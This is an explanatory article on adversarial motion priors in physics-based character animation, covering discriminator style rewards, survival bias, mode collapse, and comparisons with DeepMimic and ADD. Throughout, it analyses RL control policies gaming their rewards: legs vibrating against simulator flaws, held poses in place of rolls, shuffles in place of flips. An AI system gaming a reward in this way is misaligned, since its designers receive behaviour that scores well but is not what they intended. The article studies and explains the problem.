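# How policies exploit learned style rewards in physics-based character control

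## How a learned discriminator rewards a simulated character for moving like the data

Physics-based character control is the part of computer animation that moves characters by simulating forces instead of playing back stored poses. It shares many methods with robotics. A character may be a person, a dog or a dinosaur, and it consists of rigid body parts connected by joints. A physics engine calculates how gravity, contact with the ground and the torques at the joints move these parts at each instant. An animator who draws each frame can put a foot anywhere, but a simulated character falls over unless its joints apply the right torques at the right moment.

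In current work, the controller that determines how the joints push is usually a neural network, called the policy. The policy takes in the state of the body (the positions, rotations and velocities of its parts), usually together with a goal such as a direction to walk in, and outputs a target angle for every joint. A small spring-like controller at each joint then applies a torque that pulls the joint towards its target. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) ran the policy 30 times and the physics 1,200 times per simulated second. Its humanoid had 34 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and its dog had 64.

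The policy learns which targets to output by trial and error, starting from random weights. The simulator runs the character, a reward function assigns a number to every time step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. Peng and colleagues needed 100 to 300 million time steps for each policy. At 30 steps per second, that is between 39 and 116 days of simulated movement, which gives the policy plenty of time to stumble on any behaviour the function rewards, whether or not its designer intended it.

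### Why hand-written rewards gave way to learned ones

A reward for walking forward at a given speed takes one line to write, but a reward for walking like a living creature is much harder to write. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a reward only for matching a commanded velocity. The robot matched the velocity very well by vibrating its legs against the ground at high speed and with large torques. This technique depends on inaccuracies in the simulated physics and would probably have wrecked the real machine.

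The same experiment included two remedies. One was a hand-written style reward with 13 terms, most of which penalized specific faults such as large torques, abrupt changes of action, collisions, and joints close to their limits. The other was a reward learned from 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd. The table gives each policy's speed and its cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so lower is more efficient.

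| Style reward | Speed reached when commanded to go at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 0.4 m/s | Cost of transport at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 m/s | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 m/s | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Learned from dog motion | 0.36 m/s | 1.07 | 1.12 |

The hand-written reward works here, but tuning it is laborious. Each term needs a weight, the weights interact, and a new task or body can mean tuning them all again. Animators had long used general principles such as symmetry, stability and low effort for the same purpose, but Peng and colleagues point out that these do not suit every behaviour. Low effort, for example, is a poor guide to a spin-kick. The learned reward has a small drawback too. The robot ran about a tenth slower than commanded, as the table's first column of figures shows.

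Reference motion, which shows how the character should move, offers a way to avoid the tuning. It comes from motion capture, which records a live performer's joint movements, and from hand-animated clips. The most direct way to use it is motion tracking, which rewards the character at every time step for being close to the clip's current pose. This is hard to beat for a single clip, but with a collection of clips, the system also needs a way to choose which pose of which clip the character should match. The usual solution is a separate motion planner, which Peng and colleagues describe as a considerable piece of engineering. Exact tracking is also often undesirable. For example, a character that has to punch a target at an arbitrary distance must depart from every clip it has.

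The alternative is to learn the measure of resemblance. In 2016 Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which borrowed an idea from image generation. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and its output determines the policy's reward. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, so the reward changes. GAIL's discriminator took a state and the action taken in it and produced a probability D, and the reward was −log(1 − D).

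Two problems kept GAIL from producing convincing animation. The first was that its discriminator takes a state and an action as input, but a motion clip contains no actions, because nobody knows what joint targets would have produced the actor's movements. A 2018 variant by Torabi, Warnell and Stone instead gives the discriminator a transition, which is two consecutive states. The second and harder problem was quality. Adversarial training is unstable, and the full-body motions it had produced by then looked clearly worse than tracked ones. To close that gap, Peng and colleagues developed the adversarial motion prior (AMP), which applies GAIL to transitions with a number of changes to keep training stable.

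### One round of AMP training

Training alternates between running the character and updating the networks. In each round, the current policy controls the character for 4,096 time steps. Episodes start from random states in the reference clips, so the character experiences the middle of a jump as early in training as the beginning. On most tasks, an episode ends as soon as any part of the character's body except its feet touches the ground.

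Every two consecutive states form a transition, and the discriminator scores each one. It does not receive the full states. The training code first reduces each state to a set of discriminator features:

- the linear and angular velocity of the root, which is the pelvis;
- the rotation of each joint;
- the velocity of each joint;
- the three-dimensional positions of the hands, feet and other end-effectors.

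The root velocities and end-effector positions are relative to a coordinate frame that moves and turns with the character, so a step north and the same step east give identical features. The features include no contact forces or joint torques. They also don't include the goal, which allows the same kind of discriminator to serve any task. Because a transition spans a thirtieth of a second, it holds no record of what the character was doing a second ago.

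From the features of both states the discriminator computes a single number, D. Its training pushes D towards +1 on transitions from the reference motion and towards −1 on transitions from the policy, by minimising

E_data[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²]

where E_data is the average over reference transitions and E_policy the average over the policy's. This least-squares loss comes from image generation, where Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed it as a replacement for the usual probability output. A probability flattens out near 0 and near 1, so samples that differ a great deal in quality can receive almost the same score, and a learner gets little indication of which way to move. A squared error keeps growing with the distance from its target.

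The style reward is then

r = max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²]

which always lies between 0 and 1. A transition with D = −1 earns nothing, one with D = 0 earns 0.75, and one with D = 1 earns the full 1. Three quarters of the reward thus lies in the lower half of the scale: getting from "clearly the policy's" to "could be either" pays three times as much as getting from there to "clearly the data's". Beyond D = 1 the reward falls again, so an extravagantly high score does the policy no good.

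When the only aim was to imitate one clip, Peng and colleagues used the style reward alone. For every task with a goal, they added half the style reward to half the task reward, which is given for achieving the goal. In the task of walking in a given direction at a target speed, the task reward is exp(−0.25 × (speed error)²), so a character that is 1 m/s too slow gets 0.78 instead of 1 and loses 0.11 from its total. A fall in style reward from 0.75 to 0.53 reduces the total by the same amount. A policy that can correct this speed error by moving a little oddly will therefore do so whenever its style reward falls by less than 0.22.

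At the end of each round, the learning algorithm updates the policy on the new batch. The discriminator trains on samples of 256 reference transitions and 256 policy transitions. The policy transitions come from a replay buffer, which stores motion from the current and recent rounds. The discriminator therefore compares the reference data with motion from a mix of recent policies, which keeps it from fitting only the latest batch. The buffer's size is 100,000. If that figure counts transitions, the buffer covers about 24 rounds.

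The last term in the discriminator's loss is a gradient penalty. If D slopes upwards at a real reference transition, the policy can increase its reward by overshooting the real motion. The penalty discourages such slopes by adding the squared norm of D's gradient with respect to the features, averaged over the reference transitions and multiplied by half of a coefficient that Peng and colleagues set to 10. They found the penalty to be the most important of the components they tested by removal.

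Five years later, the method is regularly used on humanoid robots. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to cross stairs, gaps and platforms. They used the same targets and reward formula, but their discriminator takes short sequences of states instead of single transitions. When they removed the style reward, the success rate in simulation dropped from at least 99% to zero on three of nine terrains, and all three require the robot to lift its legs high. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) also uses the same reward formula.

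The rewards used alongside the style reward have changed. *Hiking in the Wild* gives the style reward a weight of 0.25 and combines it with 26 hand-written terms, while the passive-walking paper gives nine tenths of the weight to the task reward and one tenth to style. In such systems, the hand-written terms may suppress a bad habit that the discriminator would have allowed, and odd motion in the finished robot may equally come from one of those terms. The style reward's effect is easier to isolate in the original experiments, which combine it with at most one task reward.

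### What the reward measures when the discriminator is ideal

The formulas determine what the style reward would measure if the discriminator were perfect. Suppose that it could represent any function whatever, that it had unlimited motion from both sides, and that there were no gradient penalty. Take one particular transition, and let p be how often the reference motion shows it and q how often the policy produces it. (Strictly these are probability densities.) The transition contributes

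p (D − 1)² + q (D + 1)²

to the loss. An unrestricted discriminator can choose D separately for every transition, so it is enough to minimise this expression by itself. Its derivative, 2p(D − 1) + 2q(D + 1), is zero when

D = (p − q) / (p + q)

Mao and colleagues give the general version for any pair of target values; this is the case of +1 and −1. Subtracting 1 leaves −2q/(p + q). Square that, take a quarter, and the style reward becomes

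r = 1 − (q / (p + q))²

A policy that imitates the data perfectly produces every transition as often as the data does, so q = p, D = 0 everywhere, and the reward is 1 − (1/2)² = 0.75.

A policy that matches the data perfectly earns three quarters of the maximum reward. The maximum of 1 requires q = 0, so it applies only to transitions that the data contains but the policy never makes, and the policy therefore never receives it.

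A policy can still earn more than 0.75 on transitions that it makes less often than they occur in the data, but against an ideal, up-to-date discriminator its average reward cannot exceed 0.75. Suppose the reference motion is half walking and half waving, and the policy walks 80% of the time. Each waving transition earns 0.92 and each walking transition earns 0.62, so the average is 0.68. In general, the average reward is 1 minus the policy's average of 1/(1 + p/q)², where p/q is a transition's frequency in the data divided by its frequency under the policy. This function is convex and decreasing, and p/q averages at most 1 over the policy's own transitions, so by Jensen's inequality the subtracted average is at least 1/4. The average reward reaches 0.75 only if the policy imitates the data perfectly.

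One is unlikely to occur in practice because the performer and the character have different bodies, and Peng and colleagues note that some recorded transitions may be physically impossible for the character to reproduce.

An average style reward clearly above 0.75 is therefore a warning sign that the discriminator differs noticeably from the ideal one for the current policy, perhaps because it is out of date. An average of about 0.75 is harder to interpret. A perfect imitator earns it, but so does any policy when the discriminator cannot distinguish the policy's motion from the data and returns 0 for everything.

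The figure also applies only to this particular loss and reward. Under GAIL's original loss, the ideal discriminator output for a perfect imitator is 1/2, which gives a reward −log(1 − D) of about 0.69, though the reward has no upper limit. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses this logarithmic reward under the name AMP. *Booster Lab* (2026) also uses the name AMP, but trains its discriminator only to score reference motion above the policy's, with no fixed targets. Comparing style rewards between papers is therefore risky.

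Peng and colleagues cite a proof by Mao and colleagues that least-squares training minimises the Pearson χ² divergence, a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Escontrela and colleagues repeat the claim. With targets of +1 and −1, the proof requires a policy objective that pulls D towards 0. AMP's reward pulls D towards 1, so the proof does not cover AMP as originally formulated. This matters little because, by the convexity argument, a perfect match still gets the best average reward against an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, and only the exact measure of mismatch is different.

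Imitation is the policy's best strategy only if the discriminator is kept up to date. Between updates, the discriminator is a fixed function, and the policy can earn the most reward by concentrating on the transitions that score highest. Updates counter this by lowering the scores of transitions the policy has started to overproduce.

The style reward compares how often movements occur in the character's motion and in the data. The formula has no term for grace, balance, effort or anatomy. Peng and colleagues trained one humanoid on a single 18-second clip of a shambling zombie, and it learned to shamble. A healthy, upright walk would not have matched the clip. If a clip contains a limp or a recording error, the ideal discriminator rewards the character for reproducing it as often as it appears in the clip.

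Conversely, an entirely lifelike movement can earn almost no reward if the policy produces it too often. If standing still takes up 1% of the reference motion but 99% of the policy's time, every frame might pass for a frame of the recording. Yet an ideal discriminator would give each of those transitions a reward of only 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, making standing still one of the worst strategies available.

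### When a high style reward counts as exploitation

Discriminator exploitation means earning a high style reward with motion that, according to people or independent measures, is unlike the reference motion. Both conditions are necessary, but the high reward is easy to forget because a video shows a strange gait and not the reward.

An example from the appendix of *AMP* illustrates the difficulty. The character had to walk in a given direction while raising one hand to a given height, and some of the policies had only waving clips as reference motion. These policies learned to raise the hand well enough but moved with a clumsy shuffle. Their reference data contained no walking to imitate, and half of the reward came from a task that required the character to travel. The discriminator may therefore have correctly given the shuffle a poor style reward, which a good task reward outweighed.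 Confirming this would require the style reward for those policies.

Three questions help to sort such cases:

1. Was the style reward high?
2. Did the motion look wrong by a judgement that does not depend on the discriminator?
3. Would further training of the discriminator have removed the problem?

Under the standard formula, 0.75 is a natural reference point for a "high" style reward. Peng and colleagues' published tables give task returns and pose errors for their policies, but not style rewards. Readers can sometimes infer that the reward was substantial, for instance when the policy had no other source of reward and still settled on the behaviour. This is weak evidence, because learning can also get stuck at a low reward when every small change lowers it further.

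A person can judge the motion independently of the discriminator by watching it next to the recording. The main numerical measure in *AMP* is the average distance between the character's joints and the performer's, relative to the pelvis. Because an AMP policy isn't synchronized with the clip, the calculation first uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align the two motions. For walking, the error was 3.0 cm with AMP and 1.8 cm with motion tracking. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on the discriminator, but the warping hides errors in tempo. The measure also needs one known clip for comparison, so it is of little use when the reference motion is a collection of 56 clips that the character is free to mix.

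Further training helps if the discriminator can represent the difference between the faulty motion and the data but has not yet learned it. The score for the faulty motion will then drop as training continues, and the policy will have to find a different motion. Further training does not help if the fault does not show up in the discriminator features, because p and q are then identical over the discriminator's input and even the ideal discriminator returns 0.

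One can test which of the two applies by holding the policy fixed, continuing to train the discriminator on its motion, and checking whether the score falls. If the score stays high, that suggests the problem is the features or a network that cannot represent the difference. More of the same training will not fix either problem, so the discriminator's inputs or architecture must change.

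## A roll that became a held pose and a flip that became a shuffle

In one set of experiments, Peng and colleagues gave the character no task and trained it on the style reward alone. Two of the results were plainly unnatural. One character held a single pose on the ground instead of rolling across it, and another shuffled forwards on its feet instead of doing a front flip. These are cleaner cases than the policies that waved well and walked badly, because no task reward could have caused the characters to depart from the clip. However, Peng and colleagues give only a few sentences on each, along with some video.

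Each policy imitated one of 20 clips, all under three seconds long. Fourteen clips were for the humanoid, four for the dog and two for a T-Rex. For every clip, the team trained three policies from different random starting weights, recorded 32 episodes of up to 20 seconds from each, and calculated the pose error after time-warping. For comparison, they ran DeepMimic, a 2018 motion-tracking method with a hand-written reward. Unlike AMP, DeepMimic gives the policy a phase variable, a number for how far through the clip the character should be.

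| Clip | Length | Pose error, motion tracking | Pose error, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 2.02 s | 0.072 m | 0.088 m |
| Back-flip | 1.75 s | 0.076 m | 0.150 m |
| Side-flip | 2.44 s | 0.191 m | 0.124 m |
| Front-flip | 1.65 s | 0.278 m | 0.425 m |

Motion tracking had the lower error on 18 of the 20 clips, and on 12 of those the gap was less than 3 cm. The front flip had the largest error under both methods. With AMP, the average joint was more than 40 cm from where it should have been, and the reported spread of 1.0 cm suggests that all three policies failed in much the same way.

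### Why two consecutive poses were not enough for a roll

The roll in the table is a success. But when Peng and colleagues removed the velocities from the discriminator features, the character tended to settle into a fixed pose on the ground. They plot learning curves for this variant but do not say in the text how many policies behaved this way.

The result seems odd, because a transition contains two consecutive poses and subtracting one from the other gives the velocity. Peng and colleagues make this point but report that the two poses were insufficient for some motions. They don't explain why, but some invented numbers illustrate a likely reason.

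Suppose a hip turns at 3 radians per second during the roll and its angle varies over a range of 2 radians. At 30 frames per second, the hip turns 0.1 radians between frames. Without velocity features, the discriminator has to distinguish a moving hip from a still one by a difference of 0.1 between two inputs that each vary over a range of 2. A velocity feature would be 3 for the moving hip and 0 for the still one.

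The gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from using such a faint difference. Suppose the discriminator is as simple as possible, a weighted sum of its inputs, and must score the moving hip 1 point higher than the still one. If it has only the angles, it needs a weight of 10 on the second angle and −10 on the first, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. The squared norm of its gradient is then 10² + 10² = 200, and AMP's loss multiplies this by 5, for a penalty of 1,000. A discriminator that returns 0 for everything has a total loss of only 2, so training will push the discriminator to ignore the difference. If each of the two states includes a velocity feature, weights of 1/6 on those features are enough, and the penalty is about 0.28.

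Real discriminators are less constrained than this. A neural network's output can be flat at the real transitions, where the penalty applies, and steep somewhere between them and the held pose. Dividing each input by its range, say 6 radians per second for the velocity, would also help, because the two signals would then be 0.05 and 0.5, a ratio of 10 instead of 30. Still, if the network's only inputs are angles, the whole drop in score has to happen within a twentieth of the feature's range, and the penalty favors smoother functions than that.

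A reward can also favour stillness without a style discriminator. In *Skeleton2Stage*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned neural networks that generate dances from music. The reward rose with how well a simulated character could copy the dance, since physically impossible motion is hard to copy. The networks drifted towards freezing, because a dancer who barely moves is easy to copy and rarely slides a foot or puts an arm through the body. To counter this, they added a second reward based on the velocity and acceleration of the generated motion. In both studies, the remedy was to make speed an explicit quantity.

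### Why staying on one's feet can pay better than a flip

The front-flip policy had velocity features, so the explanation for the held pose does not apply to the shuffle. Peng and colleagues call the shuffle a local optimum, meaning a behaviour that any small change makes worse, even though a very different behaviour would be better. They say the character shuffled to avoid falling. It learned to avoid falling because of how the reward interacts with the end of an episode.

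AMP's style reward is never negative, and a fall usually ends the episode, so a character that falls earns nothing for the steps that would have followed. Behaviour that keeps the character upright and earns a little at each step therefore has an advantage over behaviour that earns more but risks a fall. Researchers in imitation learning call this survival bias.

The bias can make imitation fail even with an ideal discriminator. A perfect imitator earns the highest average reward per step, but the learning algorithm maximises the total, which extra steps can also increase. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with two places and a goal. The expert goes from place 1 to place 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A looping policy goes from place 1 to place 2, back to place 1, to place 2 again, and then to the goal.

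Half of the looper's steps go from place 1 to place 2, the same share as the expert's. A quarter go to the goal, compared with half of the expert's, and a quarter go backwards, which the expert never does. A discriminator fully converged on this policy gives these three kinds of step probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 0 of coming from the expert. GAIL's reward for them, using natural logarithms, is 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99 (each step counts 1% less than the one before), the total reward is 2.44 for looping and 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

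AMP's formula leads to the same result. The three steps earn rewards of 0.75, 0.89 and 0, so looping is worth 2.35 and the direct route 1.63. The looping policy earns less per step than the expert but takes twice as many steps. Training therefore still favours looping, even though the discriminator identifies the backward step perfectly and that step earns no reward.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) make a similar argument in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Their oracle gives a fixed reward whenever the agent takes exactly the expert's action and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows the expert until just before the goal, then alternates between right and wrong actions, collects at least as much discounted reward as the expert if the discount factor is about 0.618 or more, and the factors used in practice are nearly always higher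 than that.

In these examples the episode ends when the agent succeeds, so avoiding the end is clearly a fault. AMP ends the episode when the character falls, which designers usually want it to avoid. But avoiding falls becomes a problem when a policy early in training can hardly attempt the motion without falling.

### The discount decides which behaviour wins

Some invented rewards show how this might work for the front flip. Suppose shuffling earns 0.3 per step and can go on for a full 20-second episode of 600 steps, while an attempted flip earns 0.7 per step for 30 steps before the character lands on its back and the episode ends.

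| Discount | Total for shuffling | Total for the failed flip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 29.9 | 18.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

The shuffle's discounted return is well above the failed flip's at a discount factor of 0.99, equal to it at about 0.98, and well below it at 0.95. The failed flip does better at 0.95 because that discount factor gives almost all the weight to the next second or so, when the flip is still going well.

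Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 for imitating single clips and 0.99 for experiments with a task. They report that the smaller value let the character imitate a clip more closely, though they don't explain why. We would expect this result if survival bias was holding policies back. But the front-flip policy shuffled at 0.95, where attempting the flip has the higher return in the table. So either the rewards in the example are wrong for this policy, or survival bias isn't the whole explanation.

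The rewards could easily be wrong. If the attempted flip ends within 10 steps, a third of a second, the shuffle earns more even at a discount factor of 0.95. A failed flip could plausibly be that short early in training, especially because many episodes begin in the middle of the clip, with the character already in the air. The shuffle also earns more if the attempt lasts 30 steps but is so clumsy that it earns less than about 0.38 per step. A policy that has mastered the flip and earns 0.75 at every step collects 15 at this discount, compared with 6 for the shuffle. But an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps has to go through half-learned flips that end badly before it reaches the mastered one.

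Even an ideal discriminator could give the shuffle its reward of 0.3. A front-flip clip probably begins and ends with the performer upright. If such moments make up a fifth of the clip and the policy spends all its time in them, an ideal discriminator's score D is about −0.67. This is much closer to the policy's target of −1 than to the data's target of 1, but AMP's reward formula still converts it to 1 − (1/1.2)², or about 0.31 out of a maximum of 1.

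### How much survival bias matters in practice

Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect by leaving the discriminator untrained. It returned 0.5 for every input, so the agent earned the same positive reward at every step whatever it did. On Hopper, a benchmark in which a one-legged robot has to hop forwards without falling, the agent reached a score of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's. Although it had received no information about the expert, it did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

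Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in a much larger comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, in which they trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. On five of the tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, but its advantage disappeared when the experimenters corrected for the end of the episode. They conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias, not from imitation. The discount was also among the most important settings in their study.

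In these benchmarks, survival bias looks like skill because the task is mostly to stay up. With a flip, the bias works against the skill, because attempting one risks a fall. The experiments show that the bias exists and can be large, but not how much it contributed to the shuffle, since none of them used AMP's reward or a motion-capture clip.

Several remedies exist, but most would do little for the flip. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. This works when the demonstrations also end, as in their robot-arm tasks. An arm trained with GAIL's positive reward failed completely at those tasks despite 600 demonstrations, while the corrected version learned quickly. But a front-flip clip contains no falls, so the discriminator would learn that the state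 after a fall is unlike the data and give it the minimum reward. In AMP that minimum is 0, which is already the value of a fall.

Fixed-length episodes have the same problem. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) follows a common practice and runs every episode of its simulated locomotion tasks for 1,000 steps, whatever happens. With this setup, a character that failed a flip would lie on the floor and earn almost no reward for the remaining steps, unless it also learned to get up.

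Jena and colleagues propose rewards that can be negative as well as positive, so that bad steps are penalized. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward in the flip example reverses the ranking. At a discount of 0.99, the shuffle is now worth about −20 and the failed flip about +5. At the start of training, however, almost everything the character does earns close to zero from the discriminator, which becomes about −0.5 per step after the subtraction. Falling over immediately is then the quickest way to stop accumulating negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with a mixed-sign reward commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating.

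Motion tracking can solve this more directly by ending the episode when the character's pose strays too far from the clip. A character that shuffles through the airborne part of the clip then loses the rest of its reward, as it would if it fell. Peng and colleagues point out that AMP cannot use this rule in the same way. AMP has no clock, so there is no single correct pose at each moment.

### Whether the discriminator was at fault

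The main text of the AMP paper gives no style rewards for these two policies, so the case for exploitation is incomplete. Both motions were clearly wrong, since a person watching would notice at once that the character is not rolling or flipping, and the front flip also has an error of 0.425 m.

There is good reason to think the discriminator's inputs caused the held pose, since the behaviour changed when the comparison changed the features. Survival bias cannot explain it, because Peng and colleagues disabled early termination for rolling, where the body has to touch the ground, so a character gained no extra time by lying still.

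It is less clear that the held pose scored well. If the performer never stops during the roll, no transition in the clip has two identical poses, so an ideal discriminator would give the held pose zero reward, even without velocity features. If the discriminator instead cannot detect motion at all, and the held pose resembles 3 of the clip's roughly 60 transitions, the reward is still only 0.09, because the policy produces that pose all the time and the clip shows it 5% of the time.

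So either the discriminator was much worse than this, or the policy was stuck at a low reward because its first clumsy movements out of the pose earned no more than holding it. Velocity features could have helped in either case, by lowering the score of the held pose or raising the score of a first attempt to move. Only the first explanation would make this a case of exploitation.

Training the same discriminator further might not have removed the held pose, because the gradient penalty would still have discouraged the sharp distinction the discriminator needed to make. The paper does not report training the discriminator further with the policy held fixed, which would have tested this.

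The shuffle is a weaker candidate. An ideal discriminator could give it a style reward of about 0.3, far below the 0.75 for perfect imitation, and the policy might still prefer it to a fall. In that case, the discriminator would have scored the motion correctly, and more training would change nothing. The failure would come from how the algorithm adds up rewards and explores. A measured style reward near 0.75 would rule out this explanation.

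### Comparing the character with a set frame of the clip

*Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADD, a later method that ties the discriminator's input to the clip's timing, which AMP does not do. At every step, the training code takes the clip frame that the character should have reached and subtracts the character's positions, rotations and velocities from that frame's. The discriminator receives only these differences.

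A perfect match produces a list of zeros, which is the only example of good motion in the discriminator's training. All the bad examples are differences the policy produces. Without a gradient penalty, the discriminator could learn to give exact zeros the maximum score and everything else the minimum, so a nearly correct policy would get no more guidance than a very poor one. AMP applies this penalty at the real motion, but ADD applies it at the policy's differences so that the score falls gradually as errors grow. Applying the penalty only at the zeros gave higher tracking errors in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

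This arrangement makes both of AMP's failures easy to detect. A character that lies still matches the clip only when the clip passes through that pose, and a character that shuffles is far from its target as soon as the character in the clip leaves the ground. The table shows part of the comparison on the humanoid, with five training runs for each combination of method and clip.

| Clip | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
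|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 m | 0.009 m | 0.009 m |
| Run | 0.163 m | 0.013 m | 0.165 m |
| Backflip | 0.267 m | 0.111 m | 0.062 m |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 m | 0.144 m | 0.017 m |
| Double Kong (a vault over boxes) | 0.214 m | 0.223 m | 0.030 m |
| Sideflip | 0.387 m | 0.138 m | 0.145 m |
| Roll | 0.141 m | 0.115 m | 0.152 m |

These errors are not comparable with those from 2021. They include the pelvis's position in the world, which AMP's discriminator never receives, so an AMP character that walks well but slightly too slowly accumulates error. The AMP policies here were also trained with a discount of 0.99, although the original experiments had found 0.95 better for single clips. AMP did better than motion tracking on the side-flip in 2021, but here its error is nearly three times that of motion tracking. The different discount may have contributed, but the error measure, the simulator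 and other settings also changed.

ADD is far more accurate than AMP on most of these clips, and it matches DeepMimic on many without a hand-tuned reward. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it does poorly on running because the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from giving enough weight to the pelvis position, which makes up only three of the discriminator's many inputs.

The last two rows show the ADD character failing the side-flip and the roll. On the side-flip it learned to stand without completing the flip, and on the roll it learned to lie down and get up again. These behaviors resemble the shuffle and the held pose, and they occurred even though the discriminator received velocities and a target for every frame. Standing roughly matches the beginning and end of a side-flip. ADD also uses GAIL's reward, which is never negative, and a discount of 0.99, so all the conditions for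 survival bias are present.

Zhang and colleagues point to their decision to switch off the rule that ends an episode when the pose strays too far, which they made to treat the three methods equally. DeepMimic also ran without this rule, and about half of its runs on the backflip and the cartwheel got stuck in inferior behaviours. On the vault, its characters tripped and then ran on the spot. DeepMimic uses an ordinary hand-written reward and has no discriminator, so its results show that a character can settle for a safe imitation of part of a clip without exploiting one. This makes it more likely that AMP's shuffle had little to do with the discriminator, but the comparison does not include a front flip, so it cannot confirm this directly.

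ADD is more accurate than AMP but less flexible because, like other tracking methods, it needs a target frame at every step. It can still follow simple commands. In a test that combined walking with steering, ADD's velocity error was 0.27 m/s, compared with 0.37 m/s for AMP, and it stayed much closer to the clip. But one of the original AMP characters learned from separate clips of walking and punching to walk up to a target and then hit it, a sequence that none of the clips showed. With ADD, a motion planner would have to assemble that sequence first. AMP lets the policy use the reference motion in any order, which also allows it to leave most of the motion out.

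## Policies that repeat a small part of the motion data

Peng and colleagues write that a policy trained with AMP on a large and varied set of clips tends to imitate only a small subset of them and ignore the rest, including behaviours that might have suited its task better. This is usually called mode collapse, a term from image generation, where a network trained on many kinds of pictures may generate only a few of those kinds.

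The AMP paper doesn't report how many clips any of its policies used, and its closest measurement is evidence against policies repeating only a small part of the motion data. One humanoid was trained with 56 clips of walking, jogging and running to move at a commanded speed between 1 and 5 m/s. It walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s. Its task return was 0.90 of the maximum, compared with 0.46 for policies trained with only walking clips and 0.63 for policies trained with only running clips. An AMP policy can therefore keep several gaits when its task needs them, but the speeds don't show how many of the 56 clips this policy used.

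A character can also look repetitive even when it uses part of every clip. It may repeat a short fragment of one clip, such as the wind-up of a punch without the punch. The held pose that replaced the roll is the extreme case, a fragment one frame long. The character may also perform the whole movement on a smaller scale than the performer did, taking shorter steps or lifting its knees less.

None of the experiments described below separately tests whether a policy repeats a fragment of a clip or makes smaller movements than the performer, so almost all the published evidence is about which clips a policy imitates. The pose errors from the single-clip experiments can't identify either behavior, because a fall or a botched landing also raises the error. A direct test would measure what share of a clip's frames the character comes close to, and compare the range of each joint angle with the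 performer's.

### What an ideal discriminator gives a policy that does only half the data

Suppose half of the reference motion is movement A and the other half is movement B, with no transitions in common, and the policy performs only A. It then produces each transition of A twice as often as the data does. By the formula for the ideal discriminator, the policy earns 1 − (1/1.5)² = 0.556 per step, while B, which it never produces, would earn 1. A policy that divides its time equally between A and B averages 0.75 per step.

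Even a small shift towards B raises the average reward. Once the discriminator has adjusted to the new mixture, a policy that spends 10% of its time on B earns 0.587 for A and 0.972 for B, an average of 0.625. GAIL's logarithmic reward makes the incentive stronger because A earns 0.41 and the reward for B has no upper limit.

So an ideal discriminator does not reward mode collapse. However, a collapsed policy's motion may still look right. Each transition of A could come from the recording, and the only fault is that A performs some transitions too often and others too rarely.

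### Why policies collapse anyway

The reward of 1 for B has no effect on a policy that never does B, because reinforcement learning adjusts the policy based on what the character did. AMP partly guards against this by starting episodes at random moments from all the clips. About half of the episodes in the example therefore begin somewhere in B, but the character still has to continue B from there.

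If the character performs B for half a second and then switches to A for the rest of a 20-second episode, B takes up only 2.5% of its time, and it receives almost the full reward during those steps. To learn more of B, the character has to attempt the next step. If those attempts usually end in a fall, A is safer for the same reason that shuffling was safer than flipping. Switching from A to B mid-episode may be even harder, because the clips may contain no example of that transition.

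A real discriminator also differs from the ideal one because each training batch contains few examples of rare behaviours. The 56 locomotion clips last 434 seconds, which is about 13,000 transitions at 30 per second, and each batch contains 256 of them. With uniform sampling, a behaviour that lasts one second in total contributes an average of 0.6 transitions to a batch. The gradient penalty favours smooth functions, so the score for such a rare behaviour may depend largely on the scores of similar but more common ones. If a clumsy attempt at B then scores no better than a well-practised A, the style reward does not push the policy towards B.

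The discriminator also lags behind the policy because its replay buffer contains motion from earlier rounds, but the buffer alone is unlikely to explain a collapse that persists to the end of training. In principle, a policy could switch from one motion to another, collect high rewards until the scores caught up, and then switch back, so that it was always collapsed onto one of the two. However, the original AMP's buffer probably covers only about 24 rounds, and even the shortest training runs lasted more than 24,000.

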